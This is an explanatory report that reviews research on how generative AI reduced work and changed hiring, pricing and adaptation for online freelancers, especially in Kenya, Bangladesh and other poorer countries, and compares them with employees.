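Siddiq and Zhang looked directly for commoditisation. They collected all 201,857 searchable Upwork profiles in March 2026 and kept the 49,610 people who had started at least one contract in 2022 and listed a type of work. These freelancers had completed 2.26 million contracts since January 2021.

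The researchers gave each of 102 types of work an AI exposure score. Translation scored highest and audio production lowest.

They then examined which parts of a profile predicted how many contracts a freelancer would win. Much of a profile is text, so they converted each text into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each quarter, they used a statistical model to predict each freelancer's number of contracts from these embeddings, along with ratings, badges and hourly rates.

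Siddiq and Zhang divided the prediction among the parts of the profile using **Shapley values**, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Suppose the average freelancer wins two contracts a quarter. For one translator, the model predicts five contracts from reputation alone, three from price alone and seven from both. Reputation adds three contracts if it is included first (5 − 2) and four if it is included after price (7 − 3), so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. Price adds one or two, so its value is 1.5. Together they account for the five contracts by which this translator is predicted to beat the average. Siddiq and Zhang did the same with four parts of the profile, which required 16 versions of the model.

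| Part of the profile | What it includes | Change in the most exposed work, relative to unexposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Self-presentation | Title, description, skill tags, country | −2.8% |
| Credentials | Education, past employment, portfolio | −2.4% |
| Reputation | Past contracts, client feedback, ratings, badges | −2.9% |
| Price | Posted hourly rate | +1.1% |

Economists call the first three parts signals of human capital, meaning a worker's skills, education and experience. Their combined contribution fell by 7.8%. In the last four quarters, it fell by 10.1%, while the contribution of price rose by 1.8%.

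Much of this 7.8% fall may reflect lower demand for certain kinds of work rather than clients caring less about skill. A profile also shows what kind of work someone sells. When demand for translation falls, the model predicts fewer contracts for anyone whose title is "French translator", who has a languages degree, or whose past jobs were called "translate my website". This would happen even if clients still valued a good translator over a bad one as much as before. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the four changes must add up to roughly the 7% relative fall in contracts, but they consider the split among them informative.

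The rise in price is harder to dismiss, since falling demand alone would not cause it. But clients might have been using a high price as a sign of quality. The researchers therefore ran two further tests, which are better evidence of commoditisation:

- **Strong and weak profiles.** Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong profiles won more contracts. This lead shrank by 6.2% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by 10.3% more in the last four quarters.
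- **Expensive and cheap freelancers.** Demand also moved from higher-priced to lower-priced freelancers. Over the whole period the shift was 3.2%, which could easily be chance. In the last four quarters it was 7.9% and statistically significant.

To check how often chance could produce such results, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the types of work 2,000 times. For the last four quarters, the shuffled scores produced a shift at least as large 17% of the time for profile strength and 12% of the time for price. They produced both shifts together only 0.5% of the time, though two shifts will always occur together by chance less often than either one does. The study also measures contracts on a logarithmic scale, so busy freelancers can again show larger drops.

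The data have other limits:

- **One snapshot.** The profiles and hourly rates are all from March 2026. A translator who charged $30 in 2022 and cut the rate to $15 in 2025 counts as cheap throughout. The researchers' check on hourly contracts suggests that this was not a big problem. One person's rate typically varied by about $8, compared with a spread of $46 between people.
- **Missing people.** The sample leaves out anyone who closed their account before March 2026, and anyone who joined after 2022. If cheap newcomers took work from established freelancers, the study can't show it.
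- **Odd exposure scores.** Graphic design scores zero and most software development close to zero, because the scores rate what a language model alone could do. Image generators and coding agents have since affected both fields, so the comparison group probably lost work to AI too. This would make the measured effects too small.

It is plausible but not established that generative AI has made freelancers in exposed work more interchangeable. A client who expects similar results from any freelancer with a chatbot would have less reason to pay more for skill or experience. A Bangladeshi designer quoted in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) said that AI could make a logo in 15 minutes, a job that used to take three to five days.

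The same thing may be happening to people who correct AI drafts. Rajpal (*From Producing to Validating*, 2026) argues that clients pay less for this than they once paid for original work, and assume almost anyone can do it. Yet finding a mistake in fluent text can take more skill than writing it. Rajpal's claim about current freelancers rests on interviews from an unfinished study, but it is consistent with what happened in translation, where correcting a machine's draft has long paid less than translating from scratch.

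### What a tailored letter used to reveal

Clients on freelance sites can't meet applicants, and used to learn something about them from their cover letters. Galdin and Silbert studied this on Freelancer.com, using 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

For the study, an AI model scored each application letter from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the applicant had read the job post, understood the task and written something specific to it. Letters nearly identical to another by the same person got no credit for being specific. Clear English, a professional tone and relevant skills and experience counted for less. The site also recorded how long many applicants spent on each job post before applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

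Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on their cover letters wrote more specific ones and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Economists call such a letter a **signal**, something that reveals ability because good workers find it easier or more worthwhile to produce. A letter one standard deviation better improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250.

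ChatGPT made such letters almost effortless to write. In April 2023, Freelancer.com added its own tool, which let paying members generate a letter with one click. Letters from this tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT. Among the tool's letters, those that applicants spent longer on scored lower.

By the spring and summer of 2024, the value of a better letter had dropped from $26 to $15, and a good letter no longer predicted a five-star result. Letters' scores varied more than before, but clients seem to have realised that the differences no longer revealed much about the applicants.

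Galdin and Silbert then simulated the pre-ChatGPT market, but assumed that clients could learn nothing from the letters. This table shows how much each group's chance of winning a job changed. "Cost" means the least a worker would accept for the job.

| | Lowest-cost fifth of workers | Highest-cost fifth of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −15% | −24% |
| Least able fifth | +14% | +39% |

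Able workers lost jobs because clients could no longer identify them. They also tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't easily win by bidding less. The most able fifth won jobs 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average winning bids fell by 5%. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer had to spend time on letters. Clients were about as well off as before, because lower prices made up for hiring less able workers.

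The simulation isolates one effect of chatbots and doesn't predict what happened to the whole market. It leaves out any help that AI gives with the job itself. It also assumes that letters became worthless, but real letters kept more than half their value. Its estimate of ability is based mainly on the effort people put into their letters, so it could reflect keenness rather than ability, although it did predict five-star results.

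### What this meant for workers far from their clients

Galdin and Silbert estimate that, before ChatGPT, workers in South Asia had to bid about $49 less than workers in English-speaking countries to have the same chance of winning a job, even when clients expected the same ability from both. Their model can't separate prejudice from real differences that a cover letter doesn't reveal. But the gap doesn't seem to reflect the kind of ability that letters did reveal. When the researchers grouped workers by reputation and by how soon they responded to a post, South Asians had higher average ability than workers in English-speaking countries in nine of 12 comparisons.

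Before ChatGPT, a better cover letter could offset about half of that $49 discount. By 2024, it could offset less than a third, if the discount stayed the same. This weakened one of the few ways a capable programmer in Lahore with no record on the site could stand out.

Good English alone was probably never worth much. In a separate estimate, a higher score for English, tone, skills and experience combined was worth about $7, compared with $27 for showing an understanding of the particular job. Chatbots gave non-native speakers fluent English, but this helped them less than they might have hoped because their competitors got it too.

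For coders, the benefit of a better reputation score rose from the equivalent of bidding $28 less to bidding $46 less. This seems to contradict Siddiq and Zhang, who found that reputation contributed less in work exposed to AI. But their exposure scores put most coding among the less exposed types of work, and the fall they measured may partly reflect lower demand for translation and writing.

A rise in the value of ratings helps freelancers who already have them and puts newcomers at a disadvantage. After ChatGPT's release, the average coding job in the sample attracted 63 applications, up from 29, and each application was less than half as likely to succeed. If the same pattern held for other work, it would also have hurt the many Kenyan writers who worked through someone else's account, because the rating stayed with the account.

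Coding clients had not become noticeably more sensitive to price by mid-2024 either. A lower bid improved an applicant's chances by almost exactly as much as before ChatGPT. In Siddiq and Zhang's data, the shift towards cheaper freelancers became clear only from April 2025, so either the change came later or it mainly affected other kinds of work.

That shift could help sellers in poor countries, since they can often accept lower pay than Americans or Europeans. But Siddiq and Zhang don't report results by country, and their figures suggest that cheaper freelancers also lost work, though less than expensive ones. In the last four quarters, contracts in the most exposed work were 9.6% lower relative to unexposed work, and the gap between expensive and cheap freelancers had narrowed by 7.9%. If the two groups were equal in size, the expensive half lost about 13% and the cheap half about 6%.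 Even if nearly all freelancers in exposed work had been expensive, the few cheap ones would still have lost about 2%.

A low price is also easy to undercut. A writer in Nairobi who charges $8 an hour may win work from someone in Ohio who charges $40, then lose it to someone in Dhaka who charges $5.

There is little evidence so far that pay per job has collapsed. The average winning bid in Galdin and Silbert's coding sample fell from $113 to $108, and a change in the kinds of jobs posted may explain some of that drop. Hourly rates on Upwork were fairly stable for the freelancers Siddiq and Zhang could follow, but 61% of contracts were fixed-price, and they don't report whether average pay in exposed work fell. For freelancers who kept their accounts, having fewer contracts seems to have done more harm than lower rates.

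## How did freelancers adapt, and did it restore their income?

Freelancers moved to other fields, used AI to work faster, took AI-related jobs, corrected machine output or left online work. Some kept or replaced their income this way, but there is little evidence that freelancers in work exposed to AI recovered as a group. Most studies record what freelancers bid for or what clients offered, so they show more about how freelancers adapted than about what they earned afterwards.

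### Moving to other work

In *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2026) used Upwork's internal data to study freelancers who were already on the site before ChatGPT's release. The data cover about 6.6 million monthly records of job applications by 312,143 people, according to Knowledge at Wharton, an online magazine from one researcher's business school. Established freelancers submitted 51% to 62% fewer bids after the release, and the drop lasted nearly a year.

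Fewer bids don't necessarily mean less work, since freelancers can skip jobs they were unlikely to win. *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (2024), an earlier version of the study, found that freelancers concentrated their bids on fewer kinds of work. The researchers compared them with a similar group from a year earlier to account for people who would have gradually stopped using the site anyway. But this method can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of anything else that changed on Upwork that year.

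Freelancers adapted differently depending on their field. In copywriting and translation, where demand shrank, they were more likely to switch to a new category of work. In software and data analysis, demand held up better, but many more people competed for the work, especially international freelancers. Newcomers also crowded into the bidding for programming jobs on the platform that Liu and colleagues studied.

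It is less clear whether freelancers moved towards better-paid jobs. Knowledge at Wharton reports that established freelancers in the crowded fields placed a smaller share of their bids on contracts worth over $1,000. The published abstract reports that freelancers more exposed to AI shifted towards higher-value contracts. Both could be true, because the published version compares more exposed freelancers with less exposed ones. If the less exposed group cut its high-value bids by more, the more exposed group would seem to move up. Bidding on higher-value contracts also raises income only if clients accept the bids.

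Highly skilled freelancers were less likely to cut back, change fields or aim for higher-value contracts. Yiu and colleagues think this is because these freelancers had more to lose by moving. For example, a translator with 200 good reviews for legal contracts would have no relevant reviews as a video editor. The 2024 version of their paper found that skilled and experienced freelancers more often stayed in their field and added AI to their profiles.

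When a whole field shrinks, freelancers may have to leave it. Qiao, Rui and Xiong found that experienced translators seemed more likely to leave the market after ChatGPT's release than less experienced ones, perhaps because they had specialised so heavily that they had few other skills to sell.

Yiu and colleagues wrote in an April 2024 draft that repositioning can soften the damage to a freelancer's results on the platform, but the abstract of the published version no longer includes this claim. Liu and colleagues found that freelancers who moved into programming earned more per bid but not clearly more in total.

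Freelancers who switch fields may enter one that is also exposed to AI. Sajjad Hossain, a 24-year-old student in Bangladesh, left graphic design because AI could do the basic tasks in two minutes. He switched to academic writing, which by 2025 was losing customers to AI.

Total earnings and contracts on Upwork stayed steady through the period Yiu and colleagues studied, although spending on the platform has since begun to fall. Steady totals can hide large individual losses, as this invented example shows:

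| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 600 earning $200 each | 600 earning $120 each |
| Coders | 200 earning $400 each | 320 earning $400 each |
| **Platform total** | **$200,000** | **$200,000** |

Every writer has lost 40% of their income, and no existing coder has gained anything. Together, the 120 new coders have earned exactly as much as the writers lost, so a platform that charges commission would collect the same amount as before.

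### Using AI to work faster

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, including Sajjad, between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their own work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups.

Most of the 16 thought AI would replace someone else, and eleven said the people at risk were beginners, those who did basic tasks or those in other fields. One web developer thought that AI had been very bad for designers and writers but that web work was still in high demand.

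AI saved freelancers time. Meem Jahan, a student who builds websites, had it write about 40% of her code. But Hasan argues that these freelancers were in an **adoption bind**, in which each uses AI to avoid being replaced, while competitors and clients have the same tools, so the work looks easier and its market price falls.

For example, Sajjad said the freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but by 2025 people were charging $1 to $3. The table uses his $5 price and a later price of $2, and the other figures are invented. In the example, a designer sells 40 logos a month, and AI cuts the time for each from two hours to half an hour.

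| | Price per logo | Hours per month | Monthly income | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | $5 | 80 | $200 | $2.50 |
| Only this designer uses AI | $5 | 20 | $200 | $10 |
| Everyone uses AI | $2 | 20 | $80 | $4 |
| Everyone except this designer uses AI | $2 | 80 | $80 | $1 |

The designer is better off using AI whatever the others do. But once everyone uses it, the designer's monthly income falls by 60%, even though pay per hour has risen. To get back to $200, the designer would have to sell 100 logos a month or find other paid work for the 60 hours saved. Both are difficult in a market with too many sellers.

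AI also gives a freelancer little advantage if nearly everyone uses it. allAfrica's *Remote Work 2.0* (2026) cites a survey in which 97.5% of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over said they had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest share of any country covered.

Clients can cite AI to negotiate lower pay even if they don't use it for the job. Israt Jahan, who does search-engine and social media marketing, said that when she asked clients why they were offering less, they replied that they could do the work with AI too.

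Hasan presents the adoption bind as a hypothesis, not a measured effect. Only three of the 30 freelancers described price pressure directly, and none said their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Sajjad blamed cheap logos mainly on inexperienced freelancers, and secondarily on AI and template sites such as Canva. Most of the 30 were students whom Hasan found through personal contacts and Facebook groups. The platform data show little sign so far of a general collapse in pay per job.

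Hasan suggests tracking what clients offer for the same task over time, which would show whether prices fall as the work gets faster. A second test would be to check whether new accounts win a smaller share of jobs, since beginners may be losing the simple tasks they used to learn from.

Keeping up also takes unpaid time. Ten of the 30 said AI had forced them to change or update their skills. Freelancers have no employer to train them, and *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Rajpal and colleagues, 2026) found that they increasingly use chatbots to plan their learning and explore new skills. But they don't use them as their main way to learn, because the answers are inconsistent, often don't fit their situation and take time to check.

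### Taking AI-related jobs

Some clients now hire freelancers to build things with AI or to use it on a larger project. Chin and colleagues, from OpenAI and Upwork, counted a post as AI-related if it asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI output. They compared these posts with others for the same type of work in the same month:

- Budgets for fixed-price projects were about 52% higher.
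- Freelancers hired by the hour worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.
- The hourly rates that clients posted were only about 1.5% higher.

The higher budgets therefore seem to come mostly from bigger projects rather than better pay for the same work. If an ordinary contract pays $20 an hour for 50 hours, or $1,000, the AI-related version would pay $20.30 an hour for about 70 hours, or roughly $1,430. The extra hours help a freelancer who can't find enough work, but one who is already fully booked gains almost nothing.

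Jobs involving generative AI have made up for very little of the work that freelancers lost, at least in the early period. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhu, Tyson and Hui, 2025) analysed 1.8 million posts on Freelancer.com from January 2022 to April 2024. Only 1.7% of the posts after ChatGPT's release involved generative AI. Their typical minimum budget was 1.42 times that of other jobs, but they attracted 1.88 times as many bids.

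In Zhu and colleagues' data, AI-related posts rose from about 15 a day before ChatGPT's release to 29 a day after it, while all other posts fell from roughly 2,600 a day to 1,860. The site gained about one AI-related post for every 55 others it lost, which is too few to make up for the decline, although Zhu and colleagues write that AI-related jobs compensated for it.

Using difference-in-differences, they estimate that ChatGPT's release added about 750 AI-related posts a day, which is impossible because the site had only 29 such posts a day. The method compares the change in AI-related posts with the change in other posts, and here it used counts instead of percentages. Nearly all of the 750 comes from the fall in other posts, which the calculation counts as a gain for AI-related work.

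### Who can get the new jobs

Zhu and colleagues found two main types of jobs involving ChatGPT. About two thirds of the posts in the most common topics were for building ChatGPT into software, and the rest were for producing written content with it.

| | Building ChatGPT into software | Producing content with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average minimum budget | 3.8 times as high | – |
| Average maximum budget | 2.9 times as high | – |
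| Typical number of bids per job | 23 | 45 |

A former essay writer could most easily apply for content jobs, which pay far less than software jobs and attract about twice as many bidders. If every bidder had an equal chance, a content bid would succeed about 2% of the time and a software bid about 4%.

Freelancers who bid for AI-related work were already more active and better rated than other active bidders. They had sent bids to an average of 490 clients, compared with 10 for the others, and their average rating was 1.4 out of 5, compared with 0.25. The average ratings are probably so low because people without reviews count as zero.

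Part of this gap reflects how much these people bid, so it doesn't prove that clients shut out newcomers. If 1.7% of posts involve AI, someone who bids at random to 490 clients will almost certainly come across a few, while someone who bids to 10 has about a one in six chance of finding any. But ratings seem to have become more valuable to coders since ChatGPT's release, so newcomers probably do start at a disadvantage.

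AI-related work has also changed since 2024. Chin and colleagues found that chatbots and machine-learning models fell from 21.8% of the tasks in AI-related Upwork posts in 2023 to 17.8% in 2025. AI-written content also lost share, while video production, marketing automation and connecting AI to existing applications gained. AI-related posts more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together, such as AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics. A designer or marketer may now have a better chance at this work than in 2023, but someone whose only skill is writing still has few openings.

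### Correcting what AI produced

Some freelancers stay in their field by post-editing AI output. Translators correct machine translations, developers repair AI-written code, and Kenyan humanisers rewrite chatbot essays.

Clients pay freelancers less to finish an AI-generated draft because the remaining work looks small. Rajpal cites research showing that people pay less for AI-assisted work even when its quality is the same, because they think the worker put in less effort.

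Correcting a machine translation may still take a lot of work. If a machine gets 950 words right out of 1,000, the translator still has to compare the whole text with the original to find the other 50. Older software often produced clumsy sentences that were easy to spot, but a modern system can write a smooth sentence that means the wrong thing. The translator also has to decide whether to repair each doubtful sentence or retranslate it.

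As with transcription, a discount lowers hourly pay unless post-editing reduces working time by at least the same percentage. Translators can cite rates recommended by professional associations, but most online freelancers have no equivalent. A client who rejects their price can choose from dozens of other bidders.

Experienced coders may do better from this kind of work. Faisal Chowdhury, a web developer in Hasan's study, said clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI, then get stuck and need a fairly senior developer to finish it. If few people can do the job, the developer has some power to set the price, but a beginner who used to do the easy 60% earns nothing from these projects.

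Rajpal doubts that correction work will last, because better AI leaves fewer mistakes to correct. He also argues that people who spend their days correcting drafts get less practice at original work, so they would be less employable if the correction work disappeared. This is a prediction, but Frida Mwangi, the Kenyan transcriber, corrected software's mistakes for a while and then lost that work as well.

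Chin and colleagues count improving AI output as AI-related work, along with much larger jobs. The 52% higher average budget they report for AI-related work therefore doesn't show that post-editing pays well.

### Leaving the work

Little is known about freelancers who left. Platform records stop when someone closes an account, and most Kenyan essay writers had no account of their own. Some former writers have reportedly gone into data labelling or content moderation, and others have returned to their villages, but nobody seems to have counted them. Teresios Bundi, who once ran a house full of student writers, now works for a German development organisation, but his case is weak evidence of what happened to the students he hired.

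Data labelling could replace a typical writer's income only if the work were steady. James Oyange, a data protection officer in Nairobi, used to earn $2 an hour, or $16 a day, doing transcription and translation for AI systems through the company Appen, according to allAfrica. Working 22 full days a month at that rate would bring in about $350, more than the typical $250 that essay writers earned in 2018. But labelling projects end abruptly, and companies have already cut some of this work in Kenya. An account holder who once made $1,000 a month would have lost most of that income even working full-time at $16 a day.

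### What Kenya's government offered

Kenya's government has continued to train people for online work. It says its Ajira and Jitume programmes created more than 300,000 digital jobs in 2025, up from 99,071 in 2022, and have trained over 1.8 million young people. The government's count doesn't show how long the jobs lasted or what they paid. Such rapid growth is hard to reconcile with the fall in demand on freelance platforms, unless most of the jobs were in other kinds of work.

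The government has also turned to AI and outsourcing. Its national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 covers training and the use of AI in public services. The strategy needs 152 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion), according to Njaaga (2026), in *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. On 30 June 2026 the Cabinet set up a committee on AI and approved a policy to attract more business process outsourcing, in which foreign companies pay Kenyan firms to handle work such as customer service and accounts. Etyang (2026), in *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda*, reports that the government expects the outsourcing policy to create thousands of good jobs for young people.

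Officials defend digital work mainly by pointing to the lack of alternatives. Shadrack Mwadime, the senior civil servant for labour, said that almost a million people leave school or university each year and the economy has formal jobs for only about 300,000 of them. In Mahandara and Onyango's *New policy to create digital jobs for youth*, he also mentioned a young Kenyan who earned 400,000 shillings (about $3,100) from a single online assignment. That is roughly what a typical essay writer earned in all of 2018, so it is a poor guide to what most people can expect.

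Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, has been more direct about the losses. "The reality is jobs will be lost," he said in an August 2026 interview reported in allAfrica's *AI Will Take Some Jobs* (2026). But he also cited a World Economic Forum forecast that the world will gain 170 million jobs and lose 92 million by 2030. That forecast covers other economic changes as well as AI, and it doesn't show whether a writer in Nairobi could get any of the new jobs. Thigo advised skilled Kenyans to build products and services that create economic value, according to allAfrica's *'Jobs Will Be Lost'* (2026).

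Outsourcing firms hire people as employees, which freelance platforms had made unnecessary. This could help former freelancers, because an employee normally gets paid even in a week with few orders. The ICT ministry says the sector created 19,650 jobs in 2025, against a target of 10,000. That is close to the estimated number of Kenyan essay writers in 2018, but there is no evidence that many of them got these jobs. Much of the sector's work, such as data entry and answering simple customer questions, is also easy to automate.

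The government says the new policy will protect workers in the digital economy. More than 100 former outsourcing workers are seeking accountability for conditions they describe as exploitative, according to Nabiswa in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*.

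## What do these losses show about who AI hits first?

Most people who lost freelance work in the first years after ChatGPT's release probably lived in poorer countries, because most freelancers on the large platforms do. But there is little evidence that freelancers in poorer countries were more likely to lose work than those in rich countries who did the same tasks. How a buyer pays for the work seems to matter more than where the worker lives. Freelancers lost orders within months, while companies that adopted AI mostly kept their staff and hired fewer young people.

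### Results by worker country

Few platform studies divide their results by where workers live. The most direct comparison comes from Qiao, Rui and Xiong, who separated freelancers in the United States from those everywhere else. After ChatGPT's release, translators outside the United States had about 9% fewer jobs and American translators about 8% fewer, relative to construction designers. That gap could easily be chance, but the American estimate is so imprecise that the true loss could have been anywhere from nothing to about 17%. The comparison also groups translators in Germany and Canada with those in India and Kenya.

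American web developers gained more than those in other countries. Qiao, Rui and Xiong argue that translators lose work because clients stop ordering, no matter where the translator lives, while gains depend on how well a freelancer can use the new tool. If they are right, AI could widen the gap between countries even if translators everywhere lost the same share of orders.

Liu and colleagues, whose sample was 92% freelancers from developing economies, compared how far freelancers in developing and developed countries moved into programming. Among those who had previously bid only for work exposed to AI, the shift was about 2.3 percentage points in developing countries and 2.7 points in developed ones, again a difference that chance could explain. Freelancers in poorer countries therefore seem to have adapted about as readily, but the comparison covers their bids, not their earnings.

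Evidence on whether AI first hit freelancers in poorer countries is indirect and mixed. In Liu and colleagues' data, job posts for work exposed to AI fell by about 26% in the cheaper groups of jobs and 17% in the more expensive ones. Freelancers in poorer countries can accept lower pay, so they may have done more of the cheap jobs. But the study doesn't show who took those jobs, and the difference between the two declines is not statistically significant. Teutloff and colleagues found instead that people in high-wage countries typically did the work that AI could replace.

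The claim that educated workers in poorer countries lost most rests mainly on evidence about who was selling the affected tasks. This is good evidence about how many people lost work, but not about each person's risk. Suppose a platform has 920 writers in poorer countries and 80 in rich countries, and AI takes work from 20% of the first group and 30% of the second. Of the 208 people who lose work, 184 (88%) live in poorer countries, even though writers there are less likely to lose it.

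The same percentage loss may also do more harm in a poorer country. Liu and colleagues estimate that freelancers who stayed in exposed work lost about $1,230 a year, which is 18% of average GDP per head in developing economies but less than 2% in the United States. The $1,230 is probably too high for most of these freelancers, because Liu and colleagues assume they earned $493 every month.

Local clients are a poor replacement for foreign ones. An Indonesian freelancer told Natarajan and colleagues that domestic clients might pay $200 to $300 for work that an international client would pay $600 to $900 for. At those rates, someone who replaced every foreign client with a local one would lose about two thirds of their income.

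### Why freelancers might lose work before employees

A business that buys ten articles a month from freelancers can buy seven next month without explanation. A company that needs 30% less writing from its own staff has a harder decision, because it must either dismiss people, which may require notice and severance pay, or wait for them to leave.

Companies that shrink their staff only by not replacing people who leave do so slowly. Suppose a company has 100 staff writers, and a fifth of them leave each year. If it stops hiring and dismisses nobody, it takes about 19 months to get down to 70. None of the existing writers loses any pay, but young people who would have applied for the vacancies can't get jobs there. Freelancers would bear the same 30% cut almost immediately.

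Freelance clients could also easily use a chatbot themselves. A job post is already close to a prompt, so a client could paste the next one into ChatGPT. A manager would usually have to reorganise a staff writer's job first, since the writer also attends meetings, knows the company's products and answers colleagues' questions.

Clients cut back quickly after ChatGPT's release, sooner than freelancers did. Liu and colleagues tracked the exposed types of work over time and found that job posts fell by about 10% at once, then by roughly another 5% a month compared with the earlier trend. Freelancers' bids hardly changed at first, then fell by about 3.5% a month. Because this analysis compares exposed work only with its own past, a general slump on the platform could account for some of the decline.

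Freelancers usually have nothing to replace the lost income. Natarajan and colleagues point out that online gig workers typically lack unemployment insurance, health benefits and pensions. India has begun to extend some social protection to gig workers such as delivery riders, but has done almost nothing for those who work online.

The gap in job-loss protection is smaller between freelancers and other workers in the same country. In 2024, 88% of Indian jobs were informal, so a shop assistant in Delhi would probably not get severance pay or unemployment benefit either. Freelancers are at a particular disadvantage compared with salaried office workers in rich countries who do similar tasks.

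### What happened to employees

The best evidence on employees comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

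French companies also seem to have adjusted mainly through hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI since the end of 2022. Contract terminations fell too, and total employment did not differ significantly between companies that used AI heavily and other companies. In Finland, however, *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, from the research institute ETLA, found no effect on young workers.

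*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) covers the most countries, with a sample of 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. Chandar and Klein Teeselink counted a company as having adopted generative AI when it advertised jobs that involved using it, then compared its foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies. Studying affiliates presumably helps because the decision to adopt AI often comes from head office rather than from local business conditions.

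According to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), senior employment at the adopting companies rose by 6.7% over five years and junior employment fell by 3%. Juniors' share of the workforce fell by 1.9 percentage points. At those rates, an office with 30 junior and 70 senior employees would end up with about 29 juniors and 75 seniors. Most of the fall in the junior share comes from hiring seniors, as Chandar and Klein Teeselink also conclude.

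These losses are much smaller than the fall of a fifth to a third in freelance writing posts, but the two figures measure different things. A freelance job post offers new work, so the fair comparison is with new hires. Hiring can drop sharply while total employment barely changes. For example, Raymond and Dillon found a 40% fall in junior hiring at companies that adopted GitHub Copilot.

By this measure, junior applicants may have fared about as badly as freelancers. Both depend on someone deciding to buy their work, either for the first time or again. Employees don't face that decision every week, and so far this seems to have protected them more than skill or experience has protected freelancers.

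The 41-country study also provides some evidence against the claim that poorer countries suffer first. Chandar and Klein Teeselink write that junior losses were "somewhat deeper in richer and more digitized economies". But their main comparison covers affiliates of international companies, which offer some of the better office jobs in poorer countries. It doesn't cover people who sell essays or product descriptions from home.

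### Who lost the price of a page

The Kenyan essay trade had many intermediaries, so students' spending fell by much more than writers' earnings did. For example, a student might have paid $40 for a page that earned the writer $6.

If the student uses a free chatbot instead, they save $40. The writer loses $6, or 15% of the price. The remaining $34 had gone to the essay site and, if the writer worked under someone else's account, to the account owner. How they shared it is uncertain, but if the account owner took 75% of what was left after the site's cut, the losses per page would be:

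| | Site kept half | Site kept 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Essay site | $20 | $12 |
| Account owner in Kenya | $15 | $21 |
| Writer in Kenya | $5 | $7 |
| **Total lost in Kenya** | **$20** | **$28** |

Most of the lost revenue had gone to intermediaries in either case, but 50% to 70% of it had reached Kenya. The account owner lost three times as much per page as the writer and may also have paid hundreds of dollars for an account that was now worth little.

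Writers' losses are small in dollars but large compared with what they earned. If students stop buying 1,000 pages, they save $40,000 and writers lose $6,000, which is two years' earnings for one person at a typical income of $250 a month. Writers lose less if they can sell the same hours to someone else.

Freelancers who sold directly to clients bore much more of the loss themselves. A Kenyan writer who found their own student and charged $20 a page lost the whole $20. Upwork took a 20% commission on a new client's first orders, so a copywriter who lost one of those orders, worth $40, lost $32. The essay trade is therefore a poor guide to how losses were divided elsewhere.

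AI companies seem to have received only a small part of the money that freelancers lost. Students could use a free chatbot, and Stevens calculates that American businesses cut their costs 20- to 25-fold by replacing freelancers with AI, so a business that stopped spending $100 on freelancers would spend $4 or $5 on AI. Stevens warns that these are choices by individual businesses, and that total demand for labour could still grow. But that growth would not help a writer in Nairobi if businesses spent their savings on an engineer in Texas.

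### Reasons to expect smaller losses in poorer countries

Across whole economies, poorer countries have a smaller share of jobs that AI could do. A review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reports that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 0.4% in low-income countries. eTrade for all, a development partnership led by the United Nations, carried an analysis of 25 countries with 3.5 billion people that also concludes AI will affect jobs more gradually in the Global South.

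The broadest study of this question is *Disruption without dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a joint paper by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. It covers 135 countries and about two thirds of the world's employment. It also finds higher exposure in advanced economies, especially in clerical and professional jobs. But the same job can involve different work in different countries. Using skills surveys, Gmyrek and colleagues found that people in developing countries did far fewer non-routine analytical tasks, even in occupations rated as highly exposed.

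Yet even in low-income countries, people in the jobs AI could most easily automate are often already online, so they could lose work fairly quickly, according to the ILO's summary of the study. But people whose work AI could improve often lack a reliable connection. The jobs at risk include clerical and administrative posts, which are among the better jobs in these countries and have been a route into decent work for women and young people.

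These predictions are based on exposure scores, not measured losses. The argument fits online freelancers particularly well because they are all already connected to the internet. They can also lose work as soon as clients in rich countries adopt AI, even if few people in their own country use it. According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, fewer than 10% of working-age people use AI in most Sub-Saharan African countries. Low use may delay changes in a Nairobi office that serves local customers, but it doesn't protect an essay writer whose customers are students in Wisconsin.

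Online freelancers are a small group, however. The often-repeated claim that gig work makes up 12% of the global job market is based on the World Bank's questionable estimate of 435 million online workers. The 3.3 million people who had completed ten projects or earned $1,000 on a platform made up less than 0.1% of the same global workforce. Even among freelancers, average measured losses were modest. The Upwork study's figures imply that writers lost roughly 11% to 14% of their contracts in the first five months after ChatGPT's release. National employment figures can therefore look healthy while a small group loses much of its income.

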